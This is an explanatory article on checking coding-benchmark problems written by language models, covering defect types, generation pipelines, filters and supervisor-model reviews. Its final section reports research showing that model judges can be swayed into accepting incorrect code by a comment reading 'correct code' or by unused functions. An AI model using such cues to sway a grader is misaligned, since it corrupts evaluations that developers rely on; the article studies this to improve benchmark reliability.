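# Quality control for coding benchmark problems written by language models

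## What a generated coding problem contains and how it can be defective

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well language models write code. A computer runs and grades each answer. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and engineers use the scores to choose between models. Because writing problems by hand is slow, some benchmark makers now have a language model, called the generator model, do part of the writing. Generator models make mistakes, as human problem-writers do, and one mistake in a problem can produce a wrong grade for every model that attempts it. Quality control means finding faulty problems and repairing or discarding them before anyone uses the benchmark.

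### The parts of a problem

Most coding problems have three parts: a problem statement that describes what the tested model's code must do, a reference solution that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, and a test suite that automatically runs an answer on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. MBPP+, a set of 378 Python problems for beginners, has exactly these parts, according to *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026). Benchmarks that use whole software projects need more parts. SWE-Bench Pro, which takes its tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, also has a packaged copy of the project in which the code can run and a script that applies the tests and reads their output, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

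An invented example will serve for the rest of this discussion. The statement reads: "Write a function `top_words(text, k)` that returns the k most frequent words in the text." The reference solution and the two tests are:

```python
def top_words(text, k):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.split():
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    ranked = sorted(counts, key=lambda w: (-counts[w], w))
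    return ranked[:k]

assert top_words("red blue red", 1) == ["red"]
assert top_words("red blue red blue green", 1) == ["blue"]
```

The function counts the words, sorts them from most to least frequent, puts equally frequent words in alphabetical order and returns the first k.

The usual score is Pass@1. For a single problem, as Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *CoreCodeBench*, define it, Pass@1 records whether the first solution that a model generates passes all the tests. For a whole benchmark it becomes a percentage of problems. The later version of the same paper, by Fu, Guan and colleagues (2026), uses the name AC@1. The measure is all or nothing: an answer that fails one test out of fifty scores the same as an answer that does not run. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) names this inability to tell near misses from total failures as a limit on its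 own results. CoreCodeBench therefore reports a second measure, the AC Rate:

AC Rate = (tests passed by the answer − tests passed beforehand) / (all tests − tests passed beforehand)

If four of a problem's ten tests pass before the model writes anything and seven pass after it answers, the AC Rate is 3/6, or 50%, and AC@1 is zero.

Under either measure, the tests alone decide the grade, so the grade is right only if the tests match the statement's definition of a correct answer. Dan and colleagues consider a task valid when every answer that satisfies the instruction passes and all other answers fail. Similarly, a problem is sound if its statement gives enough information to write a correct answer and its tests accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. No finite set of tests can catch every possible wrong program, so in practice the tests need only catch the wrong answers that models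 are likely to write. A defective problem can produce false rejections, in which a correct answer fails the tests, or false acceptances, in which a wrong answer passes them.

### Kinds of defect

The word-count problem is missing a requirement, because its statement does not say what to do when two words are equally frequent. Python's built-in `Counter` returns tied words in order of first appearance, so a model that uses it answers "red" where the second test expects "blue". The answer fails even though it does everything the statement asks for. Published benchmarks contain the same defect. *Position: Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points to a problem in MBPP, the parent of MBPP+, that asks for a function "to calculate the dogs' years" but gives no conversion formula. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues,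 2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of research-level scientific programming. Among the defects that took scientific knowledge to detect, the largest group was 77 unspecified conventions. One problem asked for a matrix factorisation that two sign conventions satisfy equally well, but its tests accepted only one of them.

A gap in the problem statement affects grades only if a test depends on it. Without the second test, no answer to the word-count problem would fail because of ties. *TestJack* (2026), a study of how to audit coding benchmarks, reports underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. In two of the study's cases, every audited answer passed the official tests. The gap showed only when the auditors added a test that the reference solution passed and every model's answer failed, because the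 reference and the models followed different reasonable readings of the prompt.

A statement that contradicts the reference solution is worse than one that omits a detail. Suppose the statement did specify that ties go to the word that appears first, but the reference solution still sorted tied words alphabetically. A model that follows the instruction now fails the second test, while a model that ignores it may pass. Dan and colleagues discarded a similar task, in which the test passed the function a different type of object from the one specified in the instruction. When a model writes the statement by describing existing code, it can introduce a contradiction just by misreading that code.

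Tests can also check for behaviour that no reader would think was part of the task. A test for the word-count problem might check that the file contains a helper function named `count_words`, only because the reference solution has one. Dan and colleagues put such cases in the same category as missing requirements. Adding a sentence about ties fixes a missing requirement, but adding one about the helper function would give away how the reference solution works, so they discarded tasks whose tests checked for incidental details of the reference. A milder defect occurs when the statement asks for the k words in any order but the test compares the answer with a list in one particular order, so correct answers fail at random.

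Weak tests accept incorrect solutions. Without its second test, the example would only check that the function returns "red" for the text "red blue red", so a function that returns the first word of any text would pass. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests covered only the error cases of a new storage layer, so a read function that always reported failure and a write function that did nothing both passed.

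A problem statement can give the solution away. For example, "Count the words in a dictionary, sort by negative count and then by word, and return the first k" leaves the model little to do except translate English into Python. One SWE-Bench Pro instruction specified which block of code to change inside which function; the repaired version describes only the error that users of the code should see. People disagree about this defect more than about the others. Of the 45 defect reports on SWE-Bench Pro that engineers rejected as unfounded, 26 were about leaked solutions.

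A problem can also be too trivial to be useful, even if it has no errors. Suppose a model only has to restore the last line of the reference solution, `return ranked[:k]`. The tests will grade the answers correctly, but nearly every model will pass, so the results won't help tell models apart.

Finally, the reference solution or the grading setup may not work. Cao and colleagues show an MBPP reference solution that calls an undefined function. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They attributed 247 of these to the grading setup or the packaged environment, 141 to unstated requirements, 34 to insufficient tests, 22 to leaked solutions and 15 to contradictions. Humans wrote those task specifications, so defects on this scale are not unique to generated problems.

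False rejections far outnumber false acceptances in both of the large audits. Hu and colleagues found 263 defects in 65 problems; 192 of the defects caused the tests to reject correct answers, and only 8 made the tests too lenient. Some of that imbalance may come from the way auditors search, since they are more likely to notice a strong model failing an easy problem than a wrong answer passing the tests.

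### CoreCodeBench and the division of labour

The defects to expect in a problem depend on who wrote each part. CoreCodeBench is a useful example because it describes its procedure in detail and publishes the marking scheme its human reviewers used. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Meituan posted the first version in July 2025 and published a revised version at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in July 2026. The ACL version has 1,524 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including the machine-learning library transformers. (The first version reports 1,545 problems, but its counts by type add up to 1,526.) In the ACL version, 1,104 problems concern a single function, and these fall into three types.

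| Type | Problems | What the tested model receives | What a model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 511 | A file with a block of code removed, and a description of the missing code | The description |
| BugFix | 315 | A file with a faulty block, the tests and the error messages | The faulty block |
| Test-driven | 278 | A file with a block removed, and the tests | Nothing |

The other 420 problems combine several functions that call one another. In all the problems, the reference solutions and tests come from the projects themselves. A language model also chose which block to remove. To avoid trivial problems, Fu and colleagues told it to skip functions that only set initial values or return a result, and required blocks of at least ten lines.

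In a Development problem, the generator model (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024) can omit a requirement, contradict the code or reveal too much, but it cannot weaken the tests, because the projects' developers had already written them. Those tests carry their own risk, since developers write tests to protect their own implementation and may not have considered how someone else would rewrite it. In EffiBench, a benchmark of 1,000 problems about efficient code, by contrast, human programmers wrote the reference solutions and an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generated the tests. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) reports defects in 122 of the 1,000 problems, all in the tests, and among the most common were checks of order on unordered results. A validation run exposed these defects. Such runs are good at finding tests that fail correct code but poor at finding tests that are too weak.

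The division of labour also explains why Fu and colleagues had people inspect only Development problems. They argue that the other types derive from existing code and tests, without any model-written context. This is not quite accurate for BugFix problems, where one model designs the error and a smaller one writes the faulty code, and it does not hold for multi-function problems that include Development problems. In a BugFix problem, though, the tests still define the task, so a clumsy bug does less damage than a wrong description would.

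Hints are harder to judge in CoreCodeBench than in SWE-Bench Pro. The prompt requires GPT-4o to explain every conditional branch of the missing code, and one published sample describes a retry loop step by step and names the methods to call. Dan and colleagues allow an instruction to state what the code should do but not how the reference solution does it, so the sample would probably count as a leak under their rule. Fu and colleagues, however, want a description complete enough to determine the code. Such detail is acceptable in a benchmark that tests whether models can implement a detailed specification, but not in one that tests whether they can work out a design.

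### The order of the checks

A Development problem passes through several checks before entering CoreCodeBench. The makers remove the chosen block and run the project's tests, which must now fail; if they still pass, they do not depend on the missing code. The generator model then writes the problem's description. A supervisor model, a second language model that papers also call a critic or discriminator, reviews the description, and the generator revises it. The information gain filter then keeps problems whose description raises the pass rate of a few baseline models, and some that no baseline model solves. Finally, human reviewers score the remaining problems for readability, accuracy and completeness.

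Three rates describe such a pipeline, and papers do not always keep them apart. A retention rate is the share of problems that survive one particular filter. The qualification rate is the share of inspected problems that meet the human reviewers' marking scheme. The yield is the share of all generated candidates that survive every check. With invented counts:

| Check | Problems entering | Problems surviving | Rate |
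|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail once the code is gone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% retention |
| Supervisor model | 800 | 720 | 90% retention |
| Information gain filter | 720 | 360 | 50% retention |
| Human reviewers | 360 | 288 | 80% qualification |

The yield is 288 out of 1,000, or 28.8%, although the reviewers approved 80% of the 360 problems they saw. Human review takes time, so reviewers often see only a sample. If they inspect 100 of the 360 at random and pass 80, the qualification rate is still 80%, but the yield becomes an estimate, and about 52 defective problems would remain among the 260 uninspected ones. The headline figure for CoreCodeBench, 78.55%, is a qualification rate for Development problems, although it appears in the ACL abstract as a "validity yield".

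### How many benchmarks have any checks

Cao and colleagues surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, most of them with no particular connection to generated problems, and found no quality assurance for 46.0%. Benchmark makers checked 45.8% manually, 1.2% by running the code and 6.4% by other methods, such as heuristic rules. These shares add up to almost 100%, so the survey apparently counted each benchmark under only one method, and the 1.2% probably understates how often makers run their code.

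Some passages of the survey give the total as 572, which appears to be left over from an earlier count. The larger total fits the data better, because 45.8% of 572 would be 262 benchmarks, and the survey counts 277 with manual checks in 2024 and 2025 alone (84 in 2024 and 193 in 2025). New benchmarks of all kinds rose from 210 to 316 between those years, so the share with manual checks rose from 40% to about 61%.

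The survey's annotators recorded no check if a paper described none, so the 46.0% must include some makers who checked their problems but did not report it. The growth in manual checking also needs caution, because the annotators counted a spot check of a random sample the same as a review in which engineers examined every problem.

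## Screening problems by running code and measuring how models perform

Automatic checks usually come before human review because they are cheap. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building tests for one of its generated competition problems at about four US cents. Some checks only run code, which can show that the reference solution, tests and environment work together. Others measure how often language models solve a problem. These solve rates also depend on the problem statement, but they are harder to interpret.

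### Removing code and rerunning the tests

CoreCodeBench builds its problems from working software that developers already use. Fu and colleagues pair each test file with the source file it tests and keep only the tests that pass on the unmodified project. After removing a block of code, they rerun the tests to confirm that at least one now fails. This step, which they call the retest, excludes problems that a model could pass by leaving the gap empty. For BugFix problems, the faulty code must have valid syntax but fail at least one test. For problems that combine several functions, they also confirm that the tests reach every function whose body they have emptied.

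The word-count problem would pass the retest because removing the body of `top_words` makes both of its tests fail. It would pass even with only its weak first test, since the retest requires just one failure. However, a test that fails when code is missing may still pass when the code is wrong.

Fu and colleagues made two small manual checks of this stage. They inspected 50 removed blocks and found that all contained essential logic. To see whether the tests were strict enough, two engineers compared the original code with ten model-written answers that had passed Test-driven problems. All ten were logically equivalent to the original, including two that used a different method. Fu and colleagues conclude that any passing answer is correct, but ten answers are too few to support that. Even if one in ten passing answers were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no wrong answers about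 a third of the time.

### Generating tests from a solution

Benchmark makers who start without tests need some other source of expected outputs. A model can write them directly, but on difficult problems it often gets them wrong. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCodeBench*, get them by running code instead. Their benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. They build a problem in this order:

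1. A generator model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites a snippet of real code from GitHub as a self-contained solution.
2. The same model writes test inputs: up to three simple ones to show in the statement, and at least seven others, including edge cases, to keep private.
3. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs the solution on those inputs and records the outputs.
4. The model combines inputs and outputs into tests, and the sandbox runs the solution against them.
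5. The model writes the problem statement last, working from the solution and the tests.

For 14 of the 20 languages, Chou and colleagues translated spare problems from another language instead of starting from new snippets.

The recorded outputs always match what the solution does, even if the solution is wrong. Suppose the generator model had written `top_words` so that it sorted words from least to most frequent. For the text "red blue red", the sandbox would record "blue" as the expected answer, and the run in step 4 would succeed. That run can catch a crash, an output that changes between runs, or a value copied incorrectly into a test, but not a wrong algorithm, because the expected answers come from that same algorithm.

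When the statement is written last, a program that passes the tests already exists, but the model must then state everything the tests depend on. An earlier version of *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often left out key information, such as the name of the function that the tests call. Chou and colleagues therefore set six requirements for a statement. It must name the programming language, describe the task unambiguously, name every function and class that the tests use, define the input and output formats, include examples and give no hints about the solution. Running the reference solution cannot check these requirements because the run does not use the statement, so they use a supervisor model instead.

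### Comparing separately written solutions

A second program can expose a wrong algorithm if it does not contain the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues rely on this in UniCode, whose problems are new variants of competition problems and so have no existing solutions. A language model first writes a brute-force solver, which uses the simplest possible method even if it is very slow. For the word-count task, such a program might recount the whole text for every word. It would be too slow for a large text, but it is simple enough that mistakes are unlikely.

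Models also write several efficient solvers. Zheng and colleagues keep the ones that match the brute-force solver on every small input, then run them on inputs too large for brute force. If more than half of these solvers give the same output, it becomes the expected answer. Otherwise a reasoning model chooses between the two most common outputs, and Zheng and colleagues discard the input if the model makes no clear choice. A finished test suite has 50 inputs: 20 random ones, 20 designed to defeat slow or careless programs, and 10 small but awkward ones.

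When Zheng and colleagues tried the method on an existing set of problems curated by people, 94.5% of the generated tests were correct. But a single wrong test can fail every correct answer to a problem. If errors were spread evenly and independently, only about 6% of 50-test suites would have none (0.945 to the power of 50). More likely, the errors cluster in a few difficult problems, but we can't work out the percentage of sound problems from the percentage of correct tests alone.

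*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of program, all written by a language model, to test competition problems. A validator rejects inputs that break the problem's stated limits. A generator produces every small case, random and extreme cases, and cases that make inefficient programs run out of time. A checker decides whether an answer's output is acceptable. Comparing the output with the reference output is not always enough, because some problems have many right answers. For instance, if the word-count problem statement allowed the list in any order, a checker would ignore the order.

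The validator and checker are generated code, so Zhou and colleagues test them too. For the validator, the model writes ten valid inputs and 30 that are invalid in only a small way. It then writes three candidate validators, and Zhou and colleagues keep the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. They choose the checker similarly, using 40 test scenarios to compare three candidates.

To measure the result, Zhou and colleagues built tests for existing problems and compared the verdicts with the official ones.

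| Problems | Submitted answers | Agreement with official verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,538 from existing datasets | 195,988 by people, half of them correct | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |
| 720 recent ones from the contest site Codeforces | 33 per problem by language models, a quarter of them correct | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two rows differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap between them. The problems are different, people wrote one set of answers and models the other, and Zhou and colleagues built the tests with OpenAI's o3 in the first row and the newer GPT-5 in the second. The 98.7% is the share of individual verdicts that matched the official ones. All 33 verdicts matched for 85.6% of the 720 problems, so about one problem in seven had at least one wrong grade.

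In the larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues started with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Tests from four earlier datasets rejected between 25.8% and 46.3% of the correct answers but accepted only 7.7% to 12.1% of the incorrect ones. This suggests that the audits of SWE-Bench Pro and SciCode did not find more false rejections than false acceptances just because of how the auditors searched. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the false rejections to invalid inputs. A correct program may crash on an input that the problem statement rules out.

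These figures come from existing problems written by people. To generate a new problem, Zhou and colleagues have the model write the statement, an efficient reference solution and a brute-force solution. They accept the problem only if the two programs give consistent answers on every test that the brute-force solution finishes in time. This check removes 27% of the problems and raises the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%.

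For every 100 generated problems, 14 start with a wrong reference solution, and about 4 of the 73 that survive the check still have one. If both figures refer to the same pool, the check removes about 10 problems with a wrong reference solution and about 17 with a correct one. The brute-force program was presumably wrong in many of those 17 cases. Losing those problems is still a reasonable trade when a model can write more candidates cheaply.

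### What a successful run leaves open

A reference solution always passes tests derived from it, even when the statement omits something the tests require. For example, the word-count statement does not mention ties, but the reference solution passes both tests. Similarly, the original code in CoreCodeBench still passes if GPT-4o's description of it leaves out a branch.

Fu and colleagues argue that a model with enough reasoning ability can solve the hardest part of their benchmark, 91 problems that each combine at least three functions, because each problem comes from code that passes its tests. But a passing run proves only that some program satisfies the tests, not that someone who has only the problem could work out which program to write.

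Comparing separately written solutions can reveal gaps in a statement if the solvers work only from that statement. If one solver returns "red" for tied words and another returns "blue", the statement probably lacks a rule for ties. UniCode's solvers roughly meet this condition because they have no earlier solution to copy. But if most of them return "red", UniCode's voting procedure makes that the expected answer, and nobody adds a rule about ties to the statement. In AutoCode, one model writes the statement and both programs, so it may build the same unstated assumption into each program. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone else could solve the problem from the statement.

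Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbox gives strong guarantees that solutions and tests agree, but cannot fully ensure the quality of the problems or the completeness of the tests.

### The information gain filter

The only way to find out whether a description is useful is to have someone use it. For each Development problem in CoreCodeBench, four baseline models try to fill in the missing code, both with the generated description and without it. The models are GPT-4o (the generator model itself), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Doubao-pro-4k and Qwen-plus-latest. Fu and colleagues then calculate:

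Information gain = average AC Rate with the description − average AC Rate without it

If the four models average 70% with the description and 30% without it, the information gain is 40 percentage points. (In information theory the same term means a reduction in uncertainty. Here it is only a difference between two pass rates.)

Fu and colleagues keep a problem if its information gain is above zero, or if both averages are exactly zero. They treat problems of the latter type as hard ones. The possible outcomes look like this, with invented scores:

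| With description | Without description | Decision | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Keep | The description helps |
| 0% | 0% | Keep | The problem is hard, or the description is too poor to help |
| 100% | 100% | Discard | The surrounding code already gives enough information |
| 40% | 60% | Discard | The description misleads the models, or the scores differ by chance |

The two versions of the paper word the second rule differently. In the July 2025 version, Fu and colleagues kept any problem that no baseline model could solve, which could include problems where the models passed some of the tests but never all of them. The ACL version requires both rates to be zero. To guard against misleading descriptions, it also removes problems that the models did better on without the description, but this cannot affect a problem with two scores of zero. Both versions report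 the same retention rate, 48.56%, so probably only the wording changed. If the 511 Development problems are all the problems that passed the filter, there were about 1,050 candidates.

In the July version, Fu and colleagues call a description with no positive gain "redundant or incorrect". The difference matters for quality because an incorrect description can make a correct answer fail, whereas a redundant one only repeats what a model could already infer from the function's name and the surrounding code.

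The filter in the ACL paper seems to have removed mainly easy problems rather than problems with wrong descriptions. Fu and colleagues ran four models on the discarded problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 92.52% of them and GPT-5 solved 92.53%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 solved 71.28%, compared with 39.70% of the Development problems that stayed in the benchmark, and Qwen-plus-latest solved 82.11%, compared with 52.96%. If most of the discarded problems had had wrong descriptions, the models would probably have solved far fewer of them.

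Gemini-2.5-Pro passed the tests on all but about 7.5% of the discarded problems, so at most that share can have been impossible. The scores do not show how many descriptions were wrong, because a strong model may ignore a bad description and work from the surrounding code.

Fu and colleagues give a different reason for discarding these problems: the problems fail to separate strong models from weak ones. That is a sensible reason to drop a problem, but it concerns difficulty rather than soundness. The claim is also only partly true of this set, since the two best models are level but Doubao-Seed-1.6 is 21 points behind them.

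A positive information gain is not strong evidence of a good description either. The AC Rate gives partial credit, so a description can omit a requirement and still raise the rate. Suppose the word-count problem had ten tests, two of them about ties, and models passed none without a description. A description that did not mention ties might raise the AC Rate to 80%. The problem would easily pass the filter, although a model would have to guess correctly how to handle ties to pass all ten tests.

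Descriptions that give away the solution score even higher. A line-by-line account of the reference code should produce a large gain, and the formula doesn't penalize it. Any gain above zero counts, so a useless description can also pass if one model happens to write slightly better code on the attempt that includes it.

Human reviewers rejected about one in five of the problems that had passed the filter, so many flawed descriptions did get through. The reviewers did not inspect the candidates that the filter had removed, which made up more than half of the total. The 78.55% qualification rate therefore applies only to problems that passed the filter, but in the July version, Fu and colleagues take it as evidence that the problems "originally generated" by their pipeline are reliable.

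### Removing easy problems

AutoCodeBench explicitly filters for difficulty. Chou and colleagues have a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, answer each problem ten times and discard the problem if all ten answers pass. This removes 25.1% of the Python problems. The rule is quite cautious, since a problem that the model solves 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of staying in. In UniCode, Zheng and colleagues similarly exclude problems that every baseline model solved.

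Removing easy problems makes a benchmark better at comparing strong models, but it also increases the share of defective problems. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems are unsolvable because their tests reject every correct answer. If the benchmark's makers drop 250 easy problems that a model solved in all ten attempts, the 100 unsolvable ones remain, and their share rises from 10% to about 13%.

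| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,000 | 750 |
| Unsolvable problems | 100 | 100 |
| Unsolvable share | 10% | 13.3% |
| Highest possible score | 90% | 86.7% |

The filter has removed sound problems, so each defect now counts for more in the final score, even though the filter has created no new defects. A model that solved 600 of the original problems, including the 250 easy ones, would drop from 60% to 46.7%. The benchmark would look much harder, and someone who saw only the new score could not tell how much of the difficulty came from broken problems.

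Chou and colleagues measured five models' scores before and after filters in AutoCodeBench's pipeline, using a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages. The difficulty filter cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.4% to 31.6%, and the other four models lost between 18 and 23 points. Losses of that size would be expected if the filter removed somewhat more than a quarter of the problems and the models could solve nearly all of those removed. When the supervisor model then rejected problems it judged faulty, all five scores rose by about 5 to 7.5 points, so the models must have failed the rejected problems more often than the ones that were kept. Removing faulty problems would raise scores in this way, but so would wrongly rejecting valid problems that were hard.

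How much the difficulty filter removes also depends on the model used for filtering. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in less common programming languages, so it fails many problems in them that stronger models solve easily, and those problems stay in the benchmark. In Elixir, 97.5% of the problems were solved by at least one tested model, compared with 65.3% in Python. Chou and colleagues cite the filter as a reason for such differences, so the scores alone don't show that the models are better at Elixir than at Python.

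### Problems that no model solves

A problem that seems hard may be broken. In CoreCodeBench, all four baseline models may fail a problem whose description contradicts its tests, whether or not they are given the description. The information gain filter then keeps it as a hard problem. Fu and colleagues do not report how many problems entered the benchmark this way.

The models tested in AutoCodeBench together solved 75.3% of its problems, leaving about a quarter that no model solved. Chou and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound on current performance and see substantial room for improvement. Some of the unsolved problems must simply be hard, but others may have a faulty test or an incomplete statement, and a pass rate of zero doesn't distinguish between them.

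One remedy is to keep only problems that some model has passed. For a smaller version of the benchmark, AutoCodeBench-Lite, Chou and colleagues drop every problem with fewer than two passes across all the tested models, then take about 1,500 of the hardest that remain. This excludes problems that are impossible to pass but not all defective ones, because a model can pass by guessing an unstated convention, and a wrong answer can pass weak tests. The rule also removes sound problems that are too hard for current models, though these would keep the benchmark useful as models improve.

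Zheng and colleagues instead had people audit 115 UniCode problems that every model had failed. They removed nine (7.8%) as invalid because the examples were ambiguous or the tests were flawed. In a general sample of UniCode problems that experts reviewed, about 2% were invalid. Both groups contain only a handful of invalid problems, so the difference is uncertain, though it is in the expected direction. A rule like AutoCodeBench-Lite's would have removed 106 apparently valid problems from UniCode along with the nine invalid ones.

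## Having a supervisor model review and revise problems

Running the reference solution doesn't check the problem statement, so someone has to read the statement and compare it with the code or the tests. Some benchmark makers give this job to a supervisor model, which can read thousands of problems at little cost. Supervisor models make mistakes, so their value depends on how many defective problems they catch and how many sound ones they spoil or discard.

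### CoreCodeBench's review loop

GPT-4o receives a missing block of code and the code around it, then writes a four-part description covering the block's purpose, its logic, the exceptions it raises and the variables it changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, then scores the description and lists its faults, and GPT-4o rewrites the description to fix them. In the July 2025 version, Fu and colleagues repeat this process twice.

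Suppose the missing block is the body of `top_words`, and GPT-4o's first draft is "Count the words and return the k most frequent." Claude's review should identify that the code also puts tied words in alphabetical order, and GPT-4o's revision should add that rule. Neither step requires the tests, because the code shows the rule.

In the rewrite prompt, which appears in both versions of the paper, Fu and colleagues give GPT-4o the missing block, the current description and Claude's comments, which they attribute to "code reviewers". They leave out the surrounding code that GPT-4o had for its first draft, and they refer to a list of variables that the prompt does not contain. Unless GPT-4o could also see the earlier conversation, it had less information when revising each description than when writing it. It could easily make mistakes in corrections that depend on the rest of the class, such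 as a correction to what a helper method returns.

The papers omit the supervisor's prompt, so readers cannot tell whether Claude saw the tests or the surrounding code. They also omit the scoring scale, the score that triggered a rewrite, how many descriptions needed rewriting, and how often Claude agreed with human reviewers. The July version mentions that a supervisor filters problems but describes only revision in its account of the loop, so it is unclear whether Claude could reject a problem outright. The ACL version mentions feedback and refinement but gives neither the scores nor the number of rounds.

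Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not have been a strict judge of completeness. Fu and colleagues also tried it as the generator model and found that its descriptions were accurate but often lacked details such as variable and function names. These omissions made the problems harder to solve. In a comparison in the ACL version, Claude scored 0.82 with GPT-4o's descriptions but only 0.39 with its own, while GPT-4o scored 0.55 with its own descriptions and 0.34 with Claude's. Claude may still notice omissions in another model's writing that it would make itself, but neither paper tests this.

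### AutoCodeBench's critic

In AutoCodeBench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 reviews each problem statement together with its tests. Chou and colleagues tell it to assume that the statement is entirely correct and to check the tests on seven points:

1. Do the names and signatures of functions and classes match the statement?
2. Do the tests involve randomness, or give results that nobody could reproduce?
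3. Do they test what the problem is meant to be about?
4. Do they handle numerical precision properly?
5. Does the way they handle exceptions make any of them invalid?
6. Do they check for anything beyond the statement's requirements?
7. Are they comprehensive?

Claude checks a problem's description against code that Fu and colleagues assume is correct. DeepSeek-R1 instead checks the tests, using a problem statement that Chou and colleagues assume is correct. In the original word-count problem, the sixth question should reveal that the rule about ties is missing. Chou and colleagues would discard such a problem, although adding one sentence would fix it.

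Each design has gaps. A statement that gives away the solution can pass all seven questions if its tests match it, even though Chou and colleagues forbid hints at the writing stage. A supervisor that compares only the description with the code has trouble when tests check exact details. Suppose a test checks the exact wording of an error message that the missing code raises. The description "raises a `ValueError` for negative k" is accurate, and a reviewer that has not seen the test may think it complete, but an answer with a different message will fail.

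If Chou and colleagues scored the same model answers before and after this review, the critic rejected at least about a fifth of the problems. The score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 17.1% to 22.0%. Even if the model had failed every rejected problem, the critic would have had to remove 22% of all the problems to produce this increase (1 − 17.1/22.0 = 0.22). Human annotators, who could see the critic's comments, later judged 87.6% of the finished problems they checked to be valid, so roughly one in eight had a defect that the critic had missed.

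### Revising and rejecting

A supervisor that only rejects problems can be described by two rates: its sensitivity, the share of sound problems it passes, and its specificity, the share of defective ones it rejects. Together with the share of candidates that were sound to begin with, these determine the quality of the remaining pool:

Share sound after review = sound problems passed / (sound problems passed + defective problems passed)

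Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 600 are sound.

| Supervisor | Sound problems left | Defective problems left | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Passes 95% of sound and 40% of defective problems | 570 | 160 | 78% |
| Passes 95% of sound and 10% of defective problems | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| Passes 70% of sound and 10% of defective problems | 420 | 40 | 91% |

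Catching more defective problems greatly improves the quality of the pool, while losing a quarter more of the sound ones barely changes it but shrinks the benchmark. A benchmark maker who can generate more candidates cheaply should therefore prefer a strict supervisor, unless it mostly rejects sound problems that are hard.

The quality of the final pool is weak evidence of how well the supervisor works unless the starting quality is known. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates were sound, the weaker supervisor in the second row would leave a pool that was 96% sound. A generator whose problems were 78% sound would match that row's result without a supervisor. For the same reason, CoreCodeBench's 78.55% qualification rate does not show how much Claude's reviews contributed.

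Revision can reach the same quality without discarding any problems. Suppose the supervisor in the second row sends the 240 defective and 30 sound problems back to the generator instead of rejecting them. If rewriting repairs 180 of the defective problems and spoils three of the sound ones, 777 of the 1,000 problems will be sound. That is again 78%, but it is 207 more sound problems than rejection would have left. Revision is particularly useful for CoreCodeBench because its 12 projects contain a limited number of suitable blocks of code.

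During revision, the generator may act on a mistaken criticism or introduce a new error while fixing an old one. If each of CoreCodeBench's two rounds consisted of a review and then a rewrite, Claude never reviewed the final text. Repeated requests for missing details also push a description towards a line-by-line account of the code, which gives away the solution. A final review in which the supervisor can only accept or reject the problem would catch some of these faults, provided that it checks for leaked solutions as well as missing details.

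### How accurate model judges are

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models in CoreCodeBench's loop, along with several others. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level contest problems and paired each with one correct and one incorrect solution by a human. The judge read the task and one solution, reasoned step by step and declared the solution correct or incorrect, without tests or a reference solution. Moon and colleagues then repeated the test after making changes that do not affect what a program does. The results for Python include these:

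| Change to the program | GPT-4o: correct passed | GPT-4o: incorrect rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct passed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 73.0% | 69.0% |

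Even without any changes, GPT-4o passed 37% of the incorrect programs, about as many as the weak supervisor in the worked example. Claude passed only 19% of them but rejected more than a third of the correct ones. With two words added in a comment, Claude passed about 35% of the incorrect programs.

Extra code also led judges to accept more incorrect programs. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, the share of incorrect programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected fell from 63.5% to 46.7%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging made it less sensitive to superficial changes, but its average accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

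A supervisor is likely to encounter such cues in generated problems. In AutoCodeBench, the generator model adds comments to its own reference solutions, and working software often contains outdated comments. If a comment in `top_words` wrongly described tied words as keeping their original order, the generator could copy this mistake into the description and the supervisor could accept it. But Moon and colleagues' error rates do not apply directly, because Claude's task in CoreCodeBench was to compare a description with correct code, which may be easier than judging a program with nothing to compare it to. Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference solution reduces these biases.

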